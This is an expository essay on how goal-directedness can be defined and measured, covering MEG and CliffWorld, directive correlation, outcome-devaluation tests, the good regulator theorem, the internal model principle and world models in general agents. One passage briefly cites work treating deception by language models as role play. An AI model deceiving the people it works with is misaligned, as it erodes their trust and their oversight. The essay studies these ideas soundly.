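The 80 per cent mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. If we start with *β* at 0 and use a multiple of 1, the model goes towards the cheese 50 per cent of the time, then 77 per cent, then 79 per cent, approaching 80. When there is more than one decision, the first step of the procedure requires working backwards from the last move, so that the value of each move includes what may follow from it. The function being maximised has only one peak, so the procedure does not get stuck at the wrong answer.

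If we don't know what the agent might want, a second algorithm also searches for the most predictive utility function, using a neural network to represent the candidates. This search can miss the best candidate, so its score is only a lower bound.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid four squares by ten. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and on 30 per cent of moves the wind also blows the agent up one square. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. Scores can be much higher than the mouse's because they add up over many moves.

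In the first experiment, agents followed the best policy but acted at random some of the time. MEG for the reward was 2.4 when 10 per cent of actions were random, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.003 at 70 per cent. For the most predictive utility function that the second algorithm found, MEG at the same three levels was 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

The second experiment used perfect policies and made the task easier by extending the goal to a longer row of squares.

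| Length of goal region | MEG for the reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MEG for the reward was lower when the goal was longer, though not at every step. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stayed high because each agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of just those squares predicted its movements better than the real reward did. (In the first row, the second column should be at least as high as the first if the search considers the real reward. It is lower, presumably because the search got stuck.)

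The score of 2.4 in the first experiment is surprisingly low. A perfect policy with a one-square goal scored 37.8, so slight clumsiness seems to have removed more than nine tenths of the score. A likely reason is that MEG's model of a fallible agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. These agents were as likely to stumble beside the cliff as anywhere else, which would make them look almost indifferent to the reward. If so, MEG can badly underrate an agent whose mistakes don't follow the model.

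MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. An investigator has to be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be intractable for large problems, and they call their experiments preliminary. The score can also depend on how finely the chosen variables divide up the outcomes. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first moves differ, since they may then spend their time in different places.

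MEG also leaves out half of Dennett's idea, because it attributes desires but not false beliefs. It calculates expected utility from how the environment really works. No policy can affect whether Smith exceeds the speed of light, so his MEG for doing so is zero. McGregor and colleagues' framework can represent what Smith believes, but it can't be used to judge whether that belief explains his behaviour well.

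### Comparing MEG with directive correlation

Sommerhoff's definition requires the response and the environment to vary together so that each pairing brings about the same outcome. The definition doesn't provide a score, but we can use the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move as one, which is how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. Neither Sommerhoff nor MacDermott and colleagues propose this reading, which is the author's own. The score captures only part of the definition because it doesn't measure whether the mouse succeeds. Like MEG, it gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese.

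To calculate the mutual information, we subtract our uncertainty about the mouse's move when we know where the cheese is from our uncertainty when we don't. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the 80 per cent mouse goes left half the time, so our uncertainty is 0.69 without knowing where the cheese is and 0.50 when we know. The mutual information is therefore 0.19, the same as MEG. The two measures differ for a mouse that always goes left.

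| Mouse | Position of the cheese | MEG for cheese | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Random | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes to the cheese | Random | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | Always left | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | Left 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always goes left | Random | 0 | 0 |

When the cheese is always on the left, the hypothesis that this mouse wants cheese predicts every move, so MEG is as high as it can be. Mutual information is zero because the cheese's location never varies. MEG compares the model's predictions with a coin toss, whereas mutual information compares them with the predictions of someone who already knows how often the mouse goes left. When the cheese is placed at random, both measures are zero, because the mouse gets the cheese only half the time and its moves don't depend on where the cheese is.

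If the cheese were always on the left of the corridor, mutual information would also be zero for a mouse that found the cheese by smell, so a zero is not evidence that a mouse lacks the goal. To find out, we have to move the cheese. Both measures are then 0.69 for the mouse that sniffs and 0 for the one that always goes left.

In this case, the two accounts differ because MEG uses the conditions in which the system actually operates, while Sommerhoff's definition includes conditions that may never arise. The difference matters for trained agents, such as one that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end. But the intentional account can also be applied beyond actual conditions, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest running MEG on situations that an experimenter has altered. *Discovering Agents*, an earlier paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that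 inspired theirs, defined an agent as a system that adapts to changes in how its environment works, which is close to the behavioural account.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to MEG and similar measures. They point out that in the corridor without cheese, MEG's score of zero is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is harmless if the score only measures evidence, and a defender of the behavioural account can put cheese in the corridor to see what the mouse does.

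Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that moves at random. MEG is zero if the utility function depends only on whether the mouse falls in. But if the function also depends on how soon, and one route is quicker, a mouse that takes the quicker route can get a positive score. They conclude that the answer depends on how we set up the problem.

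The behavioural account leads to the same answer for the same reason. Sommerhoff's third condition requires that mismatched responses fail to bring about the outcome, and with a black hole no response fails. To find out whether the mouse is after the black hole, we have to make it possible for the mouse to miss, for example by using a weaker black hole. "Falls in" and "falls in soon" are two possible goals, and an experimenter can test them separately.

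A third problem, which affects both accounts, is how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under two hours. Disturbances can help to separate such goals. In CliffWorld, MEG scored the narrow goal of reaching the nearest squares higher than the wide goal of reaching any square in the goal region, although the policy was optimal for the wide goal. Suppose we start the agent beside one of the farther goal squares. An agent with the narrow goal would set off for the others, while one with the wide goal would stay where it was. If no possible test could separate two descriptions, Dennett would say that neither is more correct than the other.

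Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats everything except the agent as a passive environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and working out the best policies quickly becomes intractable. This is less of a problem for the behavioural account. To test whether a falcon persists in chasing a pigeon that dodges, we only need to know whether the falcon changed course and whether its old course would have missed, without calculating how an ideal falcon would hunt.

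The alternative is to look for goals inside the system, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that the same goal can be realised in so many ways that there is no common trace. The experiment is limited because it used very simple networks and examined their raw weights, not their activity while running.

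They conclude from these objections that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think anyone who follows Dennett should accept this conclusion, since his account allows several equally valid interpretations of the same behaviour.

They are right that a score means nothing without a choice of variables, possible goals and conditions. But once we have chosen these, everyone who calculates correctly will get 0.19 for the 80 per cent mouse. Speed is also relative, to a frame of reference, yet we can measure it objectively in any frame we choose. The behavioural account's verdicts are likewise relative to an outcome, a range of variation and a time span. The danger is that an investigator will choose the variables or the range to get the answer she wants, or will report a score without saying what it is relative to.

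Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and observing how they behave over time under different constraints. They suggest looking for persistence, among other features. This method is much closer to the behavioural account than one would expect from their title, although they would not treat the result as a measurement of an underlying goal.

### Language models

The intentional account belongs to a wider family of views that philosophers call "interpretationism". Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to the idea that language models are "cultural technologies", which pass on what people have written, as a library does. This idea has trouble explaining how a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something new. If the model has intentions of its own, we can explain this as we would for a person, and interpretationists have a simple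 way to say that it does. Lederman and Mahowald stress that having intentions in this sense doesn't imply consciousness, sentience or intelligence, and that very simple creatures could have desires in the same sense.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar case for the language agent that planned a Valentine's Day party in Smallville. The agent had many separate conversations during the day, and little besides the goal of holding the party connects them or explains how the party came about. In Dennett's terms, attributing that goal to the agent gives a shorter description of its behaviour than listing each conversation.

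The desire that would best explain ordinary conversation is harder to identify. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and think the other person may know it. Someone interpreting a model has to find a desire that explains its words in the same way, such as wanting to help the user. A desire to produce exactly the words it produces won't do, because it would fit any output. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's MEG for its own text would not be very insightful. It would be better to measure it for something the text affects, such as whether the guests turn up.

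We also have to decide what the goal belongs to. Dung and Thormann (2026), who examine the idea that deception by language models is a kind of role play, leave open whether mental states belong to instances of a model, to threads of conversation or to something else. They cite Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, among others. An interpretationist could try each option and see which gives the best predictions. If a user asks a model to play a ruthless negotiator, "it wants the lowest price" may predict what the model says throughout that conversation but not what it says to anyone else. The desire would then more plausibly belong to the conversation than to the model.

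*Fictionalism about Personas*, a 2026 paper, accepts that everyday psychology predicts language models' behaviour well, but denies that the models therefore have the mental states it attributes to them. On this view, the negotiator is a fictional character that the model generates. Readers can use what Sherlock Holmes wants to predict what he will do, without supposing that he exists or that the printed page wants anything.

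An interpretationist can reply that Holmes never acts outside his stories, whereas a language agent can send real emails and spend money. If "it wants the lowest price" predicts which emails the agent will send, the person receiving them has the same reason to take that goal seriously as the pilot has to take the missile's goal seriously. But the goal may last only as long as the role does. To find out, we would have to change the instructions or interrupt the conversation and see whether the agent still tries to get the lowest price.

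## What does the representational account add?

An actor playing a haggler and a real haggler may say the same things for an hour, but most people would think that only the real haggler wants a low price. On the representational account, he has an internal state that stands for a low price and guides what he says, while the actor's words have some other source. If a language model were told to play a ruthless negotiator, we would check whether a state of this kind guides what it says.

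### A goal as an internal state

Woodfield (1976) divided theories of goals into externalist ones, which refer only to the outward form of behaviour, and internalist ones, which also refer to processes inside the system. He favoured the internalist kind. In his central case, someone acts because she wants a result and believes that the action will help bring it about.

The philosophers Fred Adams (1979) and Roger Faber (1986) made a more general claim. As Tugby reports it, every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and this determines what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. (Tugby lists Woodfield's book among the critical discussions of this idea, so the three did not agree on everything.)

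Adams's version grew out of cybernetics, and a car's cruise control illustrates it. The driver sets a speed of 100 kilometres an hour, which the device stores as an electrical signal. The speedometer supplies a second signal for the actual speed, and a comparator subtracts one from the other. If the car slows to 95 on a hill, the difference of 5 opens the throttle. This is negative feedback in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's sense. Adams adds that the stored signal represents the goal, whereas the speedometer's signal indicates only the actual speed. Adams and Mele (1989), in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, draw the same distinction in people, for whom perception rather than intention provides information about how a movement is going.

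According to *Emotional Actions Without Goals* (Wiegman, 2020), a goal is a single representation that both provides the criteria for selecting behaviour and determines what would count as success. A state can therefore drive behaviour without being a goal. For example, someone who kicks a broken vending machine in anger may be in a state that produces the kick but does not set any result the kick is meant to achieve.

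Scheffler's cat is easy to explain on the representational account. A state in the cat's brain stands for catching a mouse and keeps the cat crouching at the hole, whether or not a mouse comes out. The cat would lose that state if its owner brought salmon, but it has the state now. Strange shadows may spoil a hawk's strike without changing what the hawk represents. And although the cat would go after cream if it saw some, no state that stands for cream is guiding its crouching.

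The account also excludes the ball in the bowl, without Nagel's requirement that a system's parts be able to vary independently. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows that this requirement is hard to state correctly. If it means that two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it means that there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it meets it. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the system that regulates water in the blood does not meet it, because the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood separately and not to each other. Bedau attributes these problems to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. A defender of the representational account can say more simply that the pendulums lack goals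 because nothing in them represents the bottom of the swing.

### Simple systems

Douglas Ehring and Lowell Nissen objected that simple systems can have goals without representations. *E. coli* can find its way to the richer end of a channel just by comparing the concentration of food now with that a moment ago. Nothing in the bacterium obviously stands for the place where it ends up.

One reply is to accept very simple representations, as Adams did with feedback systems. The stored signal in a cruise control is a good candidate, but it is difficult to decide what else should count. The length of the float arm in a toilet cistern determines how high the water rises. If that is enough for the arm to represent the water level, then the shape of a bowl represents the place where the ball comes to rest, and the ball has a goal after all. Requiring the system to compare a stored signal with a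 reading of its present state would exclude the ball, but also the cistern and probably the bacterium.

The other reply is to accept that these systems lack goals in the representational sense. Some philosophers distinguish explicit goal-directedness, which requires representing a goal, from an implicit kind that depends only on how a system behaves. Okasha divides the literature in a similar way, separating the twentieth-century debate about apparent goal-directedness throughout the living world from a later one about which animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior" in a more demanding, psychological sense. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the original project of saying what falcons, kidneys and missiles have in common. The behavioural account could still be right about what they share, while the representational account is right about a narrower class of systems.

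### What makes a state stand for something?

Anyone who defines goals by representation has to explain what makes a state of the cat's brain stand for catching a mouse rather than catching any small animal. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular way to explain representation in physical terms uses correlations like those that engineers study in information theory. Smoke carries information about fire because the two go together, and a state of a toad's brain might stand for worms because it occurs when worms are present.

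But if a brain state represented whatever it correlates with, it could never misrepresent anything. The toad's brain state also occurs when a strip of cardboard moves lengthwise, so it would represent "worm or strip", and a toad that snapped at cardboard would have made no error. Goals are even harder to explain by correlation, because a cat can want a mouse when there is no mouse for its brain state to correlate with.

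In the mid-1980s, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed an alternative called teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by its biological function. The toad's state represents food because responding to food made it useful to the toad's ancestors. A desire represents the result it has the function of bringing about. This allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function.

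But if functions depend on goals, the explanation goes round in a circle:

1. A system has the goal *G* because an internal state of the system stands for *G*.
2. The state stands for *G* because its function is to bring about *G*.
3. Its function is to bring about *G* because doing so contributes to one of the system's goals.

Nagel, who explained functions by goals, would have accepted the third claim, but most defenders of teleosemantics reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or some other natural process of selection. Selection has no goals, so explaining functions this way avoids the circularity.

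This solution has the drawback of making goals depend on history. A missile that came together by accident would contain no representations, and so would have no goal, even if it chased aircraft perfectly. History can also leave a goal undetermined. Suppose that training a neural network is a kind of selection, and that a state in the network stands for whatever training selected it to bring about. If the artificial mouse trained only in corridors with the cheese on the right, its training doesn't determine whether such a state stands for getting the cheese or for going right.

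Adams and Mele prefer Fred Dretske's theory, which starts from information. They use "information" in a technical sense, in which a signal can't carry false information. This sense suits the speedometer better than the stored setting, which stands for 100 kilometres an hour even while the car is doing 60. Dretske came to rely on functions too, arguing in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state can acquire the function of indicating something when an animal learns to act on it.

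Barandiaran and Rama look for functions in an organism's present organisation. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on this and the heart depends on the rest of the body. This avoids both the appeal to history and the circularity. But it offers little help to anyone who thinks a missile represents its target, since the missile's parts don't maintain one another.

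In his 2018 theory, Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from several sources, including natural selection, learning and an organism's own survival. He also requires the relevant outcome to be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. Robustness in this sense is very close to plasticity and persistence, so a defender of the representational account who adopts Shea's theory has to use the main idea of the behavioural account to explain what a representation is.

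The circle is therefore avoidable, but each way of avoiding it makes something else more basic than representation. Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, argues that organisms had goals first, and that the need to guide behaviour towards them shaped their minds. Bedau mentions that people hoped to use the behavioural account as a foundation for explaining how mental states can be about things. A philosopher who defines goals by representation gives up that hope and needs another foundation.

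### Spoiling the food

We can look for evidence of representation without a complete theory of it. Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal represents the outcome it is working for.

In the classic version, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the foods, so that it came to dislike that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to work for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the other food.

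If the rats had merely acquired a habit, the sight of the lever would have triggered pressing because food had often followed. The illness would not have weakened this habit, because it came after eating, not after pressing. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. It can do so only if something in its brain connects pressing with that particular food. Psychologists take this to be a representation of the outcome.

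During the test, pressing no longer produced the spoiled food. If it had, the rats could have learned afresh that pressing led to something nasty, and even rats pressing out of habit would have slowed down. The second food was needed because illness might make rats less active or put them off the whole apparatus. Both groups had been ill, and both had eaten both foods there, so neither effect explains the difference between them.

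Extended training can also turn a goal-directed movement into a habit. Rats that have pressed a lever for long enough often keep pressing it after the food is spoiled. In a related example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. However, moving the water changes where the outcome is, while spoiling the food changes whether the rat wants it, so a rat could respond to one change and not the other.

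A defender of the behavioural account can accept all of this. The test measures behaviour, and spoiling the food is another change in conditions that the rat's behaviour may or may not match. The result is still awkward for anyone who wants to appeal only to behaviour, because the best explanation of it refers to something inside the rat. But the test supports only part of the representational account. It is evidence that the rat represents the food as a consequence of pressing, and that this affects how much it presses. It leaves open whether the rat also has a separate state that stands for getting the food as a goal, like the setting in a cruise control.

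### Goals that combine

Abel and Ho think that flexibility of this kind is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They begin with two properties of goal representations, which they do not offer as a strict definition. The first is that goals control rational behaviour. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon follows a training plan, eats well and turns up for the race. A desire that never affects behaviour lacks this property, and so does a habit that continues when it no longer makes sense.

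Second, goals are compositional: they combine systematically with one another and with knowledge. The runner can combine "run the marathon" with "avoid injury". She still goes on practice runs, but lengthens them gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch. Similarly, the rats treated the lever differently after they learned something new about a food.

Combining two goals can produce different behaviour from combining the behaviours that each goal produces. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can have the goal of getting a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of getting the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the rat starts ten metres south of the big cheese. Halfway there, the blue cheese is three metres to the west and the pink one is three metres to the east. The best route bends west for the first goal and east for the second. The average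 of the two routes runs straight north and misses both small cheeses by three metres. A rat that combined the goals before planning would visit all three cheeses.

This is a good reason to think that a system that copes with new combinations of goals contains something it can combine. A set of learned routes would not be enough, because averaging them gives the wrong answer.

Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics the distinction between an expression's form (syntax) and its meaning (semantics). In reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is usually a reward function, and they take its meaning to be a ranking of policies from better to worse. Two goals can differ in form and mean nearly the same thing. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but the second may be easier to plan with, since it is easier to think of a dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. A small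 change in form can also change the meaning. If our runner rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time, with no penalty for getting slower, her best policy is to keep slowing down and speeding up again for ever.

Some forms can't express certain goals. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward that depends only on the agent's current situation will rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. For example, a mouse comes to two junctions in turn, and both paths from the first lead to the second. We want it to turn left then right, or right then left. Let *l* and *r* be the rewards for turning left and right at the second junction. If the mouse went left at the first, *r* must be greater than *l*, but if it went right, *l* must be greater than *r*. Both conditions can't hold unless the reward can also depend on the mouse's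 first turn.

Composition may also explain impossible goals, which were a problem for the other accounts. No one has ever travelled faster than light, so no state of Smith's brain could have acquired its meaning from past successes at doing so. But Smith can represent speed, light and one thing being faster than another, and these representations get their meaning from things that exist. He can then combine them to represent something that can't happen.

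But Abel and Ho do not explain why a particular brain state has the meaning it does, so their account may still be circular. And if the meaning of a goal is a ranking of policies, two systems that rank all policies the same way have the same goal, even if they store it differently. This makes their view closer to the behavioural account than their talk of representations suggests.

### The lookup table and the planner

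The hardest case for the behavioural and intentional accounts is a pair of systems that act alike in every situation but work differently. Suppose an artificial mouse lives on a 10-by-10 grid and can see all of it. One version is a planner, which stores "reach the cheese" as its target, searches for the shortest route and takes the first step. The other is a lookup table that lists, for every possible situation, the step the planner would take.

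If only the positions of the mouse and the cheese can vary, the table needs 100 × 99, or 9,900, entries. If there may also be a wall on any of the 180 borders between neighbouring squares, there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible layouts, and the table needs about 10⁵⁸ entries. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, which is about 10⁵⁰, whereas the planner is still a short program.

The two systems compensate for the same disturbances, so on the behavioural account both have the goal of reaching the cheese. The intentional account agrees, since assuming that they want cheese predicts both equally well. On the representational account, only the planner has the goal, because no part of the table stands for reaching the cheese. Outcome devaluation can't distinguish them either, because if the planner gives up on cheese after being ill, a table that matches it in every situation must have entries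 for mice that have been ill.

In a debate about such cases on an online forum for AI safety researchers, one researcher proposed that goal-directedness is a property of a system's complete behaviour, meaning everything it would do in every environment. Two systems that always behave alike are then equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant table and the other a little man. He argued that safety depends on what a system does, so a concept meant to predict safety should depend only on that. He accepted that in practice researchers have to look inside a system, because nobody can observe its complete behaviour. But he thought they should do so to work out the behaviour, not to find the goal itself.

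Critics replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Anger makes people more likely to throw punches, and even if we care only about the punches, anger can still be an internal state that causes them. A behavioural definition of anger would also have trouble with people who are pretending to be angry. A goal may likewise be one cause of the behaviour that matters for safety. The proposer answered that if someone would act the same way in every situation whether he was angry or pretending, the difference is irrelevant to whether he will punch us. That is true of predicting punches, but it doesn't show that anger consists in behaviour. The proposer later agreed that his original argument probably failed, though he still wanted to give the same verdict on any two systems that behave alike.

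Another criticism was that the lookup table is too unlike any system we could encounter to guide our concepts. Two real, highly intelligent systems that always acted alike would probably think in much the same way. The critic's own example was AlphaGo, which searches through possible games before it moves, though one of its networks can play well without any search. It would be hard to tell from their moves that the full system and the network work differently, but knowing that they do helps us predict how each will play in positions nobody has seen.

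Part of the disagreement came from different uses of "internal structure". The proposer meant source code or the physical state of a brain, while this critic meant a more abstract description, such as "it searches through possible games". The disagreement also narrowed over time. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a later restatement of the behavioural side, argues that even a purely structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways. On either view, researchers therefore need to know which behaviours to look for.

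Perhaps we can call both the table and the planner goal-directed, in different senses. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws an analogy with automata, which are simple abstract machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. In a deterministic automaton, the present state and the next symbol fix the next state, whereas a non-deterministic one may have several possible next states. A deterministic automaton can emulate a non-deterministic one, which makes it non-deterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism. Both descriptions are correct, so we don't have to choose between them. By analogy, the table is goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

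The table and the planner act alike in every situation they can encounter on the grid, but they respond differently when someone alters them. If a programmer changes the planner's stored target from cheese to water, it goes to the water from anywhere. To do the same to the table, she would have to rewrite a vast number of entries, because each one controls a single step in a single layout. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper, proposes tests of this general kind, which use interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goal information. The difference in mechanism matters to developers who intend to keep training the mouse, but not to someone who only has to share the grid with it.

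## Does persisting under disturbance require an internal model?

Nobody will ever build the lookup table with 10⁵⁸ entries, and perhaps every real system that persists towards an outcome must contain some model of what it is dealing with. If so, the behavioural and representational accounts would pick out many of the same systems, and a test for persistence would also be a test for representation. Three mathematical results seem to support this idea.

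### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", became a slogan. They concluded that no one could still question whether the brain models its environment.

Their theorem concerns a system *S*, a regulator *R* and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. For the mouse, *S* is the side where the cheese lies, *R* is the direction in which the mouse runs, and *Z* is whether it eats. Each state of *S* occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator has some probability of giving each response in each state. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of *Z*, making the outcome as predictable as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function *h* of the state of *S*, so whenever *S* is in state *s*, the regulator responds with *h*(*s*).

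To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives two different responses in the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make *Z* more predictable, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without affecting *Z*, which leaves a mapping from states to responses.

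The slogan is stronger than this. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. An example would be a mouse that always reaches the cheese but chooses at random whether to run along the near wall or the far one.

"Model" also has a very weak sense here. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so steeply towards the hole that the ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one fixed angle. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of that position.

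Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation excludes the putter because it requires mismatched responses to fail. For systems that do meet it, *h* is just the match between response and environment that the definition already requires, so calling that match a model adds nothing about what is inside the mouse. Wentworth (2021) similarly objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator respond to *S* directly, so a device that merely copied *S* to its output would qualify as a model.

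The theorem also doesn't specify which outcome the regulator pursues. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but then judge the regulator by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcome, *Z*. That entropy is zero for a mouse that always gets the cheese, and also for one that always runs away from it. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that can't reliably keep the streets clean, so it makes the outcome predictable by letting them fill with rubbish. Another commenter replies that "good" only meant good at keeping the outcome regular. A suitable choice of *Z* can turn a problem about utility into one about entropy, but then the goal comes from whoever chose *Z*.

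### Remembering for an unknown task

Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives information, *X*, and keeps a summary of it, *M*. It acts only after receiving further information, *Y*, which determines its task.

Suppose a mouse glances down the corridor before the light goes out, and is then either 60 or 90 per cent sure that the cheese is on the left. If its only task is to run for the cheese, it should go left in both cases, so it only needs to remember "left". Now suppose a sound sometimes signals that the mouse will get a crumb, worth three quarters as much as the cheese, if it stays where it is. It should stay for the crumb if it is 60 per cent sure and run if it is 90 per cent sure, so it has to remember how sure it was.

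Wentworth proves a general version of this. If the possible tasks are varied enough that every difference in the odds matters to at least one of them, and the regulator acts optimally while storing as little as it can, then *M* corresponds exactly to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of *S* after seeing *X*. This does concern something inside the regulator. However, it needs strong assumptions, and few animals or machines act optimally with the smallest possible memory. (Wentworth measured success by expected utility. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post, returns to entropy and proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge.)

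### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different result, which is roughly that a system that eventually removes all the error caused by a certain class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate those disturbances itself. According to Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s.

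A room heater shows how it works. Let *x* be the room's temperature, *u* the heat supplied and *d* a disturbance, with

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *u* + *d*.

The term −*x* represents heat leaking out, which happens faster when the room is warmer. The target is 20 degrees, and, with no disturbance, a constant *u* of 20 keeps the room there. Then a cold front arrives and *d* becomes −5.

One response is to add heat in proportion to the shortfall, with *u* = 20 + 4(20 − *x*). The temperature stops changing when −*x* + 20 + 4(20 − *x*) − 5 = 0, which gives *x* = 19. Like the heater in the open-window test, this heater never fully removes the shortfall.

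Another heater accumulates the error. It sets *u* = 20 + *z*, where *z* grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm: d*z*/d*t* = (20 − *x*)/4. *z* stops changing only when *x* is exactly 20. At that point −20 + 20 + *z* − 5 = 0, so *z* is 5 and *u* is 25.

| Hours after the cold front | Temperature, *x* | Accumulated correction, *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 1.3 |
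| 4 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 19.7 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

This heater lets the room get colder at first, but it eventually cancels the disturbance completely. If *d* were −8, *z* would settle at 8. The heater has no outdoor thermometer, yet someone who knew the equation could infer the weather from *z*. Since *z* stays constant when there is no error, it can generate a constant signal like the disturbance it opposes. To cancel cold that came and went every day, the heater would need a part that oscillates with a daily rhythm.

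A heater with an outdoor sensor could avoid all this by setting *u* = 20 − *d*, which also gives 25. Francis and Wonham rule it out by requiring the controller to keep succeeding when the rest of the system changes. Suppose someone opens a vent and the room loses heat 20 per cent faster, so that −*x* becomes −1.2*x*. The heater with the outdoor sensor now settles at 16.7 degrees. The accumulating heater still returns to 20, with *z* at 9, of which 5 offsets the cold front and 4 offsets the vent. So *z* tracks how much extra heat the room needs, whatever the cause, and it tracks the disturbance as long as the room stays the same.

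The principle therefore connects persistence with an internal state, but only in systems that remove the error completely. The behavioural account doesn't require complete removal. The proportional heater, for example, cancels four fifths of the disturbance without accumulating anything.

More general versions of the principle need further assumptions, which Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examine in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025). One is that the controller stops responding to its surroundings once the system reaches its target. A heater in a draughty room violates this because it has to keep correcting small random changes. Another is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify. Without this second assumption, they can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including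 itself, not that it models the environment alone.

In the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the theorem, one reader complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Someone replied that this sounded about right, and that the interesting claim was that the assumptions hold for real controllers.

Thobani thinks the resulting notion of a model is still too weak. When a bicycle rides over bumps, each height of the ground compresses the suspension spring to a different length, so the spring's states correspond to the ground's. He argues that this meets the formal criteria, although nobody would say the spring has a model of the road. He thinks a real model makes predictions that an agent can use. By that standard *z* is a very poor model, since at most it could be said to predict that the cold will continue.

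### General agents and world models

The heaters each have one target. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent has to know if it can pursue many different goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, that is, how likely each action in each state is to lead to each other state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

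- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as one of its inputs, along with what has happened so far, and always chooses the same action given the same inputs.
- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "go to the lever, press it, then come back", or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth.
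- For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

If *P* is the true probability of some transition, then for *n* greater than 1 the policy determines an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

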